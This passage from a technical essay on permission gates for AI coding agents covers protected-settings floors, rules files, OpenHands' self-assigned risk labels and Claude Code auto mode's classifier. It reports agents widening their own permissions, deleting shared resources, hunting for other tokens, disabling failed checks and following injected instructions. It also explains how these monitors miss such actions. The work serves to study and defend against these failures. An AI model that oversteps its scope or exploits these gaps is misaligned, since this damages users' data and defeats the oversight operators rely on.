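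Without the floor, the settings tool saves the new address, and the API is open to the network from the next start onward. Luna opened the API this way in 5 of 6 passes. With the floor, the tool refuses the change and leaves the file as it was. Once, when this happened, Luna turned on the API, kept it on the loopback address and explained to the user that the address could not be changed through a conversation. Haiku told the user that the system left the choice of a reachable address to the user.

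In the first case, the operator asked Luna to connect one laptop, but the new address exposes the API to every device on the network for as long as the setting lasts. Whether Luna did anything wrong is debatable. The request more or less implied the change, because a laptop cannot reach an API on the loopback address, and Hossain and Mahmud call such writes compliance rather than initiative. But an operator who edits the file by hand at least sees the choice of address.

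### Why a zero needs a count of attempts

Across Luna and the Llama model, the two floor conditions included 167 cases in which a protected field was at stake. The models attempted a protected write in 65 of these cases, and none of those writes was saved. Direct requests account for 58 of the 65 attempts, so the floor was tested against strict self-widening only seven times.

Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden write in a share *q* of cases, and a share *r* of those attempts get through. An evaluation that counts only saved writes measures

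*q* × *r*

The product is zero if the defence stops every harmful action, but also if the agent never attempts one. Hossain and Mahmud had encountered this problem in Dispach's own test of prompt injection. In three runs on two models, six hostile pages led to no harmful actions, but the models had not attempted any, so the gate had nothing to block.

A prompt can lower *q*, while the floor sets *r* to zero for the fields it covers. For the floor, the code settles the value of *r*, and the 65 attempts confirm that the models put it to use. Nobody can read *r* from the code of a classifier, so there the number of attempts matters more. If *k* independent attempts all fail, the upper 95% limit on *r* is

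1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

That is 45% after five attempts and 4.5% after 65. With no attempts, the test places no limit on *r* at all.

Counting both attempted and completed violations also reveals models that keep trying. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit on each transfer. On requests that involved arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the system blocked such transfers, and completed a forbidden transfer in 41% of cases when the system allowed them. These figures come from separate conditions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many attempts were blocked. In the blocked condition, an evaluator who saw only completed transfers would have missed the attempts.

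### What the floor does not cover

The floor covers only one tool. An agent with a shell can edit the settings file directly, and enabling the shell is a capability change that the floor permits. To test this, Hossain and Mahmud followed a refusal by demanding the same result through any settings the agent could change. On one request, Luna allowed the shell tool in all five valid passes. An existing deny rule still overrode that permission, but the researchers warn that anyone relying on the floor must not give the agent a shell. Most coding agents need one, so they would also need the sandbox or separate account described earlier.

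In 98 further cases designed to get around the floor through the settings tool, the models attempted a protected write in 33 and saved none. Without the floor, they saved one in 31 of 51 such cases.

A floor also works only if its list of protected settings is complete. OpenClaw, the personal agent mentioned earlier, had a similar guard, but developers kept its list by hand and it fell behind as the product gained new settings, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. A misled model could therefore save changes that affected command execution, credentials and the operator's own controls. The guard had also missed the sandbox policy and authentication settings, according to an earlier advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw*.

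The developers first extended the protection, then in version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of protected settings with a list of the few settings the agent may change. The guard rejects changes to any other setting. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Dispach has a similar list beneath its floor, so an agent cannot change a new setting until a developer adds it to the list. Someone still has to judge correctly which of the listed settings are harmless. Since the experiment, Hossain and Mahmud have extended the floor from six fields to nine categories, including one that controls which skills may run code.

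*Exo* (2026) proposes a broader boundary for agents that rewrite their own scaffold. The agent may change the code for its prompts, memory and tools, but the stored history, privileged resources and sandboxes are in a protected layer that it cannot edit. *Exo* compares the two layers to user programs and the kernel. To prevent an agent from widening its own permissions, the permission settings would have to be in the protected layer.

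The experiment used only six wordings of each type, and repeated passes of the same request tend to give the same result, so the effective sample per type is closer to six than to 36. Luna is the only model the researchers ran twice, and they ran it with reasoning turned off. They also found a defect in Dispach that placed the user's message after the agent's tool calls from the second model call onward. Every run predates the fix, so counts that depend on later calls may change.

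### A rules file at four boundaries

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a rules file such as CLAUDE.md can restrain an agent the way a gate does. Dhuri archived the hypotheses and scoring code before the runs.

Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on small programming projects with no rules file, a rules file of 278 words, or a neutral file of similar length. All except Gemini CLI also met four boundaries:

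- a service that refused a request, beside an older route marked "do not use";
- a destructive shortcut, with a powerful access token left in a nearby file;
- a planted instruction to send a token to another address;
- a recommendation to install an invented software package.

For these tests, Dhuri added a rule about the boundary to the rules file. The vendors' permission prompts were off so that the file had to work alone. The gate was a filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests and used no model.

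Dhuri planned to run the first three boundaries without the gate and then with it, but an error in the run script put the gate in front of every run that had the rules file or no file. Dhuri could count the attempts in those runs but couldn't tell how many would have succeeded. OpenCode made all of them, 3 in 45 runs with no file and 2 in 45 with the rules file, and the gate blocked all five. Runs with the neutral file had no gate, and the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45.

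Dhuri draws no conclusion about any boundary. The plan required at least 20 runs per condition, but only 15 took place. At each boundary, the 95% interval for the rules file's effect ran from a 20-point reduction in crossings to a 20-point increase. Despite the title, the study did not show that a rules file fails to restrain an agent. Dhuri calls the file "advice" and presents this as the reading the data allow.

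One secondary result favours the file. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used the access token it had found. When the file included a rule against using such credentials, that token never reached the service, although in one run the gate blocked an attempt to use an administrator's token. Five runs per condition are too few to establish the effect.

The clearest finding is that agents interpreted the same rules differently. Codex's score on hidden tests of its programming work fell from 99.0% without the rules file to 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule required certain requests to carry a unique key, and Codex applied it to parts of the program where the task had not asked for one. That interpretation was defensible, but a control should not depend on which agent reads it, and a gate in code applies the same rule to every agent.

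### Instructions and enforcement

An instruction cannot change what the scaffold allows, as Anthropic notes, but it can strongly affect what the agent tries to do. In paired scenarios, Claude Code took overeager actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state what it was authorised to do, and in none when the prompt did. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent was matching the text of the statement instead of working out where the limits lay. That explanation fits the results from Dispach.

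They also found that the scaffold mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.1% in a scaffold that asks before continuing and up to 27.7% in more permissive ones.

Millstone and colleagues compared prompted agents with and without an outside check on their tool calls, using simulated business software. The researchers work for Redpanda, which has a production version of the system. Protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through, in 57.6% of trials without the check and 0.2% with it. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the check, 60.9% compared with 79.1% without it. Dispach's floor had no clear effect on its control requests, probably because it covers so little.

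Hossain and Mahmud cite Leong's study of 29 models as further evidence for enforcing limits rather than relying on prompts. But the study's revised version, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), narrows several of the original findings and adds caveats to the enforcement test. It no longer supports the claim that models recognised forged authority and acted on it anyway.

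Enforcement cannot replace most instructions either. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) estimates that only 4% to 16% of the security rules it found in 481 public CLAUDE.md files had a matching control built into Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be. The search missed about a third of the eligible rules, which the estimate does not cover. A deny rule can block the command that publishes a package, but no built-in rule can keep customers' secrets out of a log, because someone or something has to judge what counts as a secret.

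A ban on changing the permission mode is much easier to enforce because a request to the settings tool has to include the setting's name. Code can therefore refuse the change without judging what the user meant.

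## Risk labels that an agent gives its own actions

Most actions are harder to classify than a change to a named setting. Deleting a folder may remove temporary files or destroy the only copy of someone's work, and the command can look much the same in both cases. Some scaffolds therefore grade actions into risk tiers, such as low, medium and high, and choose the gate by tier. If the agent does the grading, the grade is a self-assigned risk label, and the agent influences which gate applies to its action.

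### How OpenHands uses the label

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes two separate components of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. A security analyser gives each tool call a risk level, and a confirmation policy uses that level to decide whether a person has to approve the call before it runs.

With the default analyser, the level comes from the agent's own model. OpenHands' *Security*, a page on the system's architecture, sets out the steps:

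1. The scaffold adds a required risk field to every tool that can do more than read.
2. The model fills in the field as it writes the tool call.
3. The scaffold takes the value out of the call and stores it with the action.
4. The analyser returns the stored value.
5. The confirmation policy compares the value with a threshold, then either runs the action or pauses the agent until a person answers.

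In this arrangement, the analyser does not assess risk itself. OpenHands' developer guide, *Security & Action Confirmation*, says that the analyser uses a separate language model, but the guide's sample code gives the agent and the analyser the same model, and the architecture page rules out any extra model call. *Harness Engineering* also found that the agent rates its own actions.

LOW is for actions that only read, such as searching files. MEDIUM covers changes to the user's data, including file edits, and HIGH covers deletions, system commands and privilege escalation. UNKNOWN means that nothing has graded the action or that its risk is unclear. The default policy, ConfirmRisky, handles the four levels as follows:

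| Threshold | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH (default) | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| MEDIUM | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| LOW | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Requiring confirmation for UNKNOWN actions follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, though a developer can turn this off. With the threshold at LOW, the policy requires confirmation for every action, so the label makes no difference. At the other two thresholds, the agent's label can determine whether anyone sees the action before it runs. The policy doesn't refuse actions outright at any risk level.

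### One deletion under two labels

In an example from OpenHands, an agent is about to delete a temporary cache folder and labels the action HIGH risk. HIGH meets the default policy's threshold, so the agent pauses for the user to approve or reject the deletion. If the user rejects it, the agent may try something safer.

Suppose instead that the agent considers the folder disposable and writes MEDIUM. The command, folder and policy are the same, but MEDIUM is below the threshold, so the deletion runs immediately. If the folder held something valuable, the user finds out after the deletion.

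In the earlier notation, the gate *f* takes a tool call with its arguments, and the label is now one of those arguments. Writing the call as a command *c* and a label *ℓ* gives

*f*((*c*, HIGH), *P*) = prompt

*f*((*c*, MEDIUM), *P*) = allow

Relabelling changes the call and leaves the policy alone, the reverse of a mode change, but both can move the same command to a weaker gate. The function *g*, which decides who may change the mode, has nothing to check when the agent relabels an action, because no setting has changed. The commands that the agent can run without anyone's consent are

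{ *c* : *f*((*c*, *ℓ*), *P*) = allow for some label *ℓ* }

At ConfirmRisky's default threshold, the agent can run any command its tools support without confirmation, just as it can under NeverConfirm, the OpenHands policy that never asks. ConfirmRisky produces more prompts only because the agent sometimes chooses to label an action HIGH.

Relabelling is more limited than a mode change because it affects a single action and leaves the label in the record for an investigator to find. Its effects can still outlast that action. For example, when an agent edits the file that holds its own permissions, the action is MEDIUM as a file edit but HIGH as privilege escalation. An agent that thinks of it as a routine edit will label it MEDIUM in good faith. The edit will then run without a prompt, and later sessions may start with looser limits.

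### The case against relying on the label

The main objection to self-assigned risk labels is that the gate relies on evidence from the agent it is supposed to restrict. Dispach's floor stopped forbidden writes however often the agent attempted them. With self-assigned labels, the agent uses the same model and the same text to choose an action and to label its risk, and a low label lets the action through. A web page that convinces the agent that a hostile script is routine maintenance therefore makes it more likely both to run the script and to label it LOW.

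OpenHands similarly warns in its guide that "the model can be manipulated" and that encoding tricks can hide dangerous commands from it. One of the guide's sample programs asks the agent to print a greeting and mark the action as high-risk, to demonstrate the confirmation prompt. The program relies on the agent choosing the label based on the wording of the request rather than the danger of the action. Text that asks for a lower label could work the same way.

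An organisation can write its own definitions of the levels, for example that any transfer of data to an outside address is HIGH. The scaffold puts these definitions in the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), so they only advise the model on how to fill in the field. The default analyser does not check that the model followed them.

No published study appears to have measured how often an agent's own LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH labels are right. Such a study would have to report two error rates for a threshold *θ*:

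false-negative rate = share of dangerous actions with *ℓ* < *θ*

false-positive rate = share of harmless actions with *ℓ* ≥ *θ*

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) provides the closest evidence. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions on a numerical scale, and varied where the action appeared. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a fresh conversation. In other conditions, the model rated an action from its own previous turn, or produced an action and rated it in the same response. The same-response format is the closest to an OpenHands label.

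When GPT-5 rated its own bug fixes in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working fix had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. That chance fell to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in the same response, mostly because it gave faulty fixes better ratings. In another setting, self-rating made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed an injected instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the document itself.

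Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the layout of the conversation. Extra reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. It was much weaker, though, when a model rated another model's code in the same layout. A developer who tests an agent's labels on a fixed set of sample actions could therefore get good results even if the labels work poorly as a gate once the agent is in use.

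These experiments used short tasks and numerical ratings, not three-level labels in long sessions, and the 0.89 concerns correctness rather than danger, so it cannot be converted into an error rate for OpenHands. But it gives a reason to expect an agent to judge an action less well while producing it than when reviewing it separately.

### What the label is good for

A self-assigned label adds little delay or expense because the model only writes one more field in a tool call it was already making. OpenHands thus avoids a second model call for every action. The agent also has more context than any other judge. Its context includes the request and the results of its earlier commands, which may show that it created the folder a command affects ten minutes ago. A fixed rule that matches the text of a command has none of this information.

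The label is most useful when an agent recognises that an action, such as a deletion, is dangerous but is so focused on its task that it doesn't ask for confirmation. If the agent writes HIGH in the risk field, the scaffold requests confirmation for it.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that such lapses were common. They collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent did something risky, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they mattered. They used these runs to build three tests, which they gave to nine models.

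| Test | What the model had to do | Average pass rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recognise the risk in a short, general description of the situation and the action | 99.3% | 98.5–99.7% |
| Identification | Recognise the risk in the full record of the run | 78.2% | 60.4–88.4% |
| Execution | Continue the run from before the risky step without creating a risk | 13.3% | 4.9–25.6% |

The models usually identified a kind of action as dangerous, but they missed the danger in about a fifth of cases when given the details, and they seldom avoided it when they had to act. The gap between recognizing danger from the details and avoiding it was not clearly smaller for more capable models, or for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering.

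The size of the gaps is less certain than the pattern. Every case was risky, so a model that labeled every case risky would have scored 100% on the first two tests, and the study gives no false-positive rate. The execution test was stricter because passing required the top safety score from a language-model judge. The study also used only situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, and the models date from 2023 to early 2025.

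As a remedy, Tang and colleagues added a verifier that used the same model as the agent. Before an action ran, the verifier looked for risky tool calls that the user had not confirmed and sent its criticism back so that the agent could try again. Another step rewrote the details of the run as a general description, the form in which the models had recognised risks best. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14.0% to 69.3%. The "55.3%" reduction in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points, and the number of failures fell by about 64%. With safety instructions in the prompt but no verifier, the average pass rate was 45.3%. Helpfulness scores for most models stayed close to those with safety instructions alone.

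This result supports asking a model about risk, but it is weaker evidence for asking within the tool call. The verifier examined a finished proposal in a separate call, whereas an OpenHands label is part of the proposal. The label may therefore miss risks that the same model could identify in a separate call.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs at a critical point and had 20 models write the next thought and action. The leading models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when the user's request could be met safely, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when there was no safe way to do exactly what the user wanted.

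Unsafe actions most often followed reasoning that did not mention the risk. A self-assigned label would probably not help in those cases, because an agent that has not identified a risk has no reason to label its action HIGH. It could help in the remaining cases, where a model described the danger and went ahead anyway. The split between these two groups is approximate, since the language models that judged the reasoning agreed with human reviewers only 68% of the time.

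Shang and colleagues also changed some scenarios so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. Of 86 decisions that had been safe, 45 became unsafe. In one scenario, models had at first checked before sending customers' personal data to an outsider, but they sent it when the user had authorised this in advance and gone away. If the lack of review affects risk labels in the same way, the labels will be least reliable in unattended runs, where mistakes are hardest to catch.

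### Labels that can only raise the tier

A scaffold can keep most of the benefit by grading each action with fixed rules first and letting the agent's label raise the result but never lower it. If *ρ*(*c*) is the tier that the rules give to a command, the final tier is

*t*(*c*, *ℓ*) = max(*ρ*(*c*), *ℓ*)

Since *t* is never below *ρ*(*c*), the agent gains nothing by falsely labeling an action LOW. If it falsely labels one HIGH, the operator gets an unnecessary prompt. Operating systems have a similar rule that lets a process give up privilege on its own but not regain it. The agent can still contribute what it knows about the context, such as the fact that an innocent-looking folder holds the only backup.

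OpenHands does something similar. One analyser matches known dangerous patterns, and a second looks for dangerous combinations, such as downloading a program and immediately running it. An ensemble then takes the highest risk level that any of its analysers returns. In the cache example, the user gets a prompt if the pattern analyser rates the deletion HIGH, even if the agent rated it LOW.

UNKNOWN is an exception because, by default, the ensemble discards UNKNOWN results if any analyser has returned a definite level. The table assumes the default policy and treats the fixed rules as a single analyser.

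| Fixed rules | Agent's label | Default ensemble | Ensemble that keeps UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | LOW | Asks | Asks |
| LOW | HIGH | Asks | Asks |
| UNKNOWN | Not used | Asks | Asks |
| UNKNOWN | LOW | Runs | Asks |

In the last row, adding the agent's own risk label removes a prompt that the fixed rules alone would have produced. OpenHands has an option that prevents this by making any single UNKNOWN result trigger a prompt. The default is surprising because the ensemble takes the opposite approach when an analyser breaks down, counting the failure as HIGH, according to *Harness Engineering*.

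The rules in OpenHands' analysers can miss dangerous text after the first 30,000 characters, or commands disguised with lookalike letters from another alphabet, and a program that calls a tool directly bypasses the analysers. The analysers also only grade actions and cannot refuse them. Hermes, another agent in the *Harness Engineering* comparison, blocks a short list of destructive commands even when the operator has turned approvals off.

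OpenHands lets developers write their own analysers. A simple one could rate every write to the agent's settings as HIGH, so that a change to the mode setting would trigger a prompt even if the agent considered it routine. The analyser would have to recognise writes made through the shell as well as the file editor.

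## A separate model that judges each action

A scaffold can also have a separate model decide whether to allow an action, as Claude Code's auto mode does with its action classifier. The classifier also checks writes to the agent's own settings files, so its mistakes can change the agent's permissions as well as damage ordinary work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as it stood in March 2026. It gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than the user wanted, misjudges what the action will affect, follows an injected instruction, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to the first two, because its internal testing had produced examples of them. The cases it is meant to block include these:

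- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent selected branches on the shared server by pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only local copies.
- A user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.
- After a login error, an agent searched the machine's settings for other access tokens.
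- An agent that wanted to share a script for debugging tried to post it on a public site.
- When a check before a deployment failed, an agent tried again with the check turned off.

All five actions would have helped with the task, and none involved an attacker. The classifier therefore has to judge whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than judging whether the action is related to the request.

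### From the rules to the classifier

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through a fixed order of steps and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. The operator's deny, ask and allow rules apply first, with exceptions such as protected paths, where an allow rule has no effect.
2. Reads and edits inside the working directory run without further review, again with an exception for protected paths.
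3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the launch of subagents.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the scaffold returns a reason to the agent, which can look for a safer way to continue.

Commands that would delete the home directory or a similarly critical location are an exception to the third step. By default, they are not sent to the classifier. Instead, the terminal prompts the operator and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

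Edits to project files skip the classifier because they are frequent and the operator can review them later through version control. But an edit can have the same effect as a command. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous development and operations tasks. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were project edits that the classifier never reviewed. The problem was worst when agents had to clean up stored files. If the expected command-line tool was unavailable, they edited the files that recorded the system's state, and 92.9% of the actions outside the permitted scope were not blocked.

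Allow rules could leave more actions unchecked, because they let commands skip the classifier. Claude Code therefore suspends the broadest ones in auto mode. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that rules covering a whole programming language were common.

Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete. Even a narrow rule that remains active, such as one allowing a single test command, may admit a harmful argument that its author did not foresee. According to Anthropic, an operator can turn on a setting that suspends every allow rule for shell commands in auto mode, so that each command has to wait for the classifier's decision.

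### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first, instructed to err toward blocking, allows or flags the action by generating a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same material, except that the final instruction is to reason carefully before deciding. The system can therefore reuse most of the first stage's computation.

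In March 2026, Anthropic reported error rates on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, many of them disguised.

| | False-positive rate, real calls | False-negative rate, overeager actions | False-negative rate, synthetic data leaks |
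|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged. It released about 95% of the harmless ones, but also about 11% of the overeager ones:

(17% − 6.6%) / (100% − 6.6%) ≈ 11%

The 17% estimate comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The figures are for a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by late November the default was Claude Sonnet 5.

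Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are dangerous in the overeager way. Applying Anthropic's rates gives these expected numbers:

| | Dangerous calls blocked | Dangerous calls allowed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The second stage lets through about one more dangerous call and avoids about 800 mistaken blocks. Even so, only around one block in six is correct, because harmless calls are so much more common. If *π* is the share of calls that are dangerous, and FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates, the share of blocks that are correct is

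*π*(1 − FNR) / [*π*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *π*)FPR]

Here *π* is 0.001, and the result is 17%. An agent that learned from experience that most blocks were mistakes would have some reason to work around them, so the scaffold includes an instruction to respect each block in good faith and look for a safer route. Most mistaken blocks make the agent retry once.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the operator. Auto mode resumes when the operator approves the prompted action. Operators cannot change either limit. The total accumulates throughout the session, so an agent cannot avoid the 20-block limit by mixing forbidden attempts with harmless actions.

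Repeated attempts matter because each is another chance for a wrong verdict. If three attempts each had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Similar attempts probably get similar verdicts, so the true figure should be lower. The limits offer less protection in unattended runs, where there is nobody to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the agent keeps working after reaching a limit, but the blocked action still does not run.

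The scaffold also blocks an action when the classifier gives no usable answer, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. This can block many permitted actions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, replaced Claude Code's default classifier model with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. The classifier then missed 1 of 24 forbidden actions, down from 10. However, Opus had refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code had treated each refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

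### What the classifier does not receive

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple reads and searches) and the project's CLAUDE.md instructions. It leaves out the agent's own prose, including its descriptions of its tool calls, because the agent could use that prose to argue for an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it or that a file was its own. The classifier therefore has to judge the command itself. If the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the classifier is supposed to assess what the script does.

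Claude Code also leaves tool results out of the classifier's input so that hostile text in them cannot influence the classifier. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can block the action without access to the file, because the user did not ask the agent to send passwords to an outsider.

The agent does read tool results, so a separate probe scans them first. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and return to the user's request. To succeed, an injected instruction has to get past the probe and then steer the agent into an action that the classifier, which hasn't read the instruction, accepts.

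When Anthropic added the agent's prose and tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record gave the agent's own account more influence. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested.

Without tool results, the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out tool results, using a common checking procedure and several models. They told the checkers exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel, but the checkers still missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without tool results, compared with 4% with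 them.

Claude Code now gives the classifier some of the missing context without passing on everything a web page or file contains. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the scaffold checks for uncommitted changes and gives the classifier the result. An operator's script can also attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read.

The separation is incomplete because the classifier receives CLAUDE.md, which the agent can often edit. Anthropic's description of the classifier's inputs also covers requests that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the session's model requests, where the same material may not be left out.

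### Work that passes to a subagent

Delegation could defeat the classifier because the main agent gives a subagent its instructions. In the subagent's conversation, those instructions appear where the user's message would, so any task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the task before the subagent starts, while the record still shows that the main agent chose it.

The classifier reviews a subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews its work and final report, in case hostile text misled the subagent partway through. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report, with a security warning at the top. The review cannot undo what the subagent has already done, but it may stop the main agent from acting on a compromised report.

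### Consent that does not cover the action

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a forced push or a deletion, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a forced push, or earlier approval of one action as approval of every similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

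The current documentation defines consent more exactly, requiring an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, but a message that also names the branch can. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier blocks the next force-push unless the user has granted standing permission.

If the user sets a restriction, such as "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until a later message from the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the review has taken place. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the restriction is lost if the user's message is removed, so a deny rule is safer for anything that must never happen.

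The classifier applies its own rules in this order:

1. Hard deny rules block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending data to outsiders.
2. Soft deny rules block destructive or risky actions.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft rules.
4. A specific request from the user clears any soft block that remains.

A chat message cannot clear a block imposed by a hard deny rule. To carry out the action, the operator has to leave auto mode, which can take the decision away from the classifier, or run the command personally. A hard deny rule is still a sentence that the classifier has to interpret. Only a deny rule in the permission system blocks an action before any model evaluates it.

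The built-in rule against bypassing auto mode is a soft rule, so a user who specifically asks the agent to make such a change may clear the block. The operator can also remove the rule by accident, because a new list of soft rules replaces all the default ones unless it includes the marker that keeps them. A repository's author cannot remove the rule, because the classifier does not read its settings from either of the project's settings files.

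A developer cannot delete an organisation's soft rules, but can add an allow rule that makes an exception to one. To set a firm limit, an administrator needs a hard deny rule or, better, a deny rule in managed settings.

### When the request leaves the scope open

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that risky actions could still get through if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues built their benchmark around such cases. Its tasks involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up files and branches, and they have a clear aim but an uncertain scope. Overall, 81.0% of the actions outside the permitted scope went through. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it let through 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

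These rates are much worse than Anthropic's because the tasks are much harder, as Ji and colleagues note. The rates measure performance on vague requests, which may be a small part of ordinary work.

In November, Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Qwen Code, a similar coding agent. While the agents worked, their checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions. The checkers did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of permitted ones.

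In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention that limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved. When the researchers added the limit to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

This was the usual pattern. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. A human reviewer with the same information could not have known the rule either. The high miss rates therefore partly measure how much the users had left unsaid. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again:

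| Checker | Forbidden actions missed: original request / scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request / scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from those above because the checkers judged the actions again. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so verdicts on ambiguous requests are not very stable.

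More capable models and more context did not reliably make up for the lack of a sentence stating the scope. In the common procedure, adding tool results without stating the scope left the average miss rate at about 60%. A checker could learn from the results who owned a file, but not whether the user wanted other people's files left alone.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. No agent proposed a forbidden action in 384 complete reruns. Qu and colleagues saw the same effect when they stated in a prompt what Claude Code was authorised to do. But Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the benchmark's answers, so every statement was complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken ones.

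### Planted attacks and unused permissions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered general failures, data leaks and security threats. Apollo shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public.

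Apollo then used a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the second set's results are better evidence that the changes work more generally. Anthropic did not report how the changes affected mistaken blocks in this test.

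Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a monitor should block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early may stop harmless drafts, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent damage. Claude Code mostly waits. An agent can freely edit a project's build instructions, but the classifier should block a commit or push that would make those instructions leak a secret.

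Tests of this kind measure only the actions someone proposes. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured which actions a gate would allow if the agent requested them. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark set in simulated banking, travel and office software. For each task, they generated tool calls that the task did not need and recorded which ones the gate would permit.

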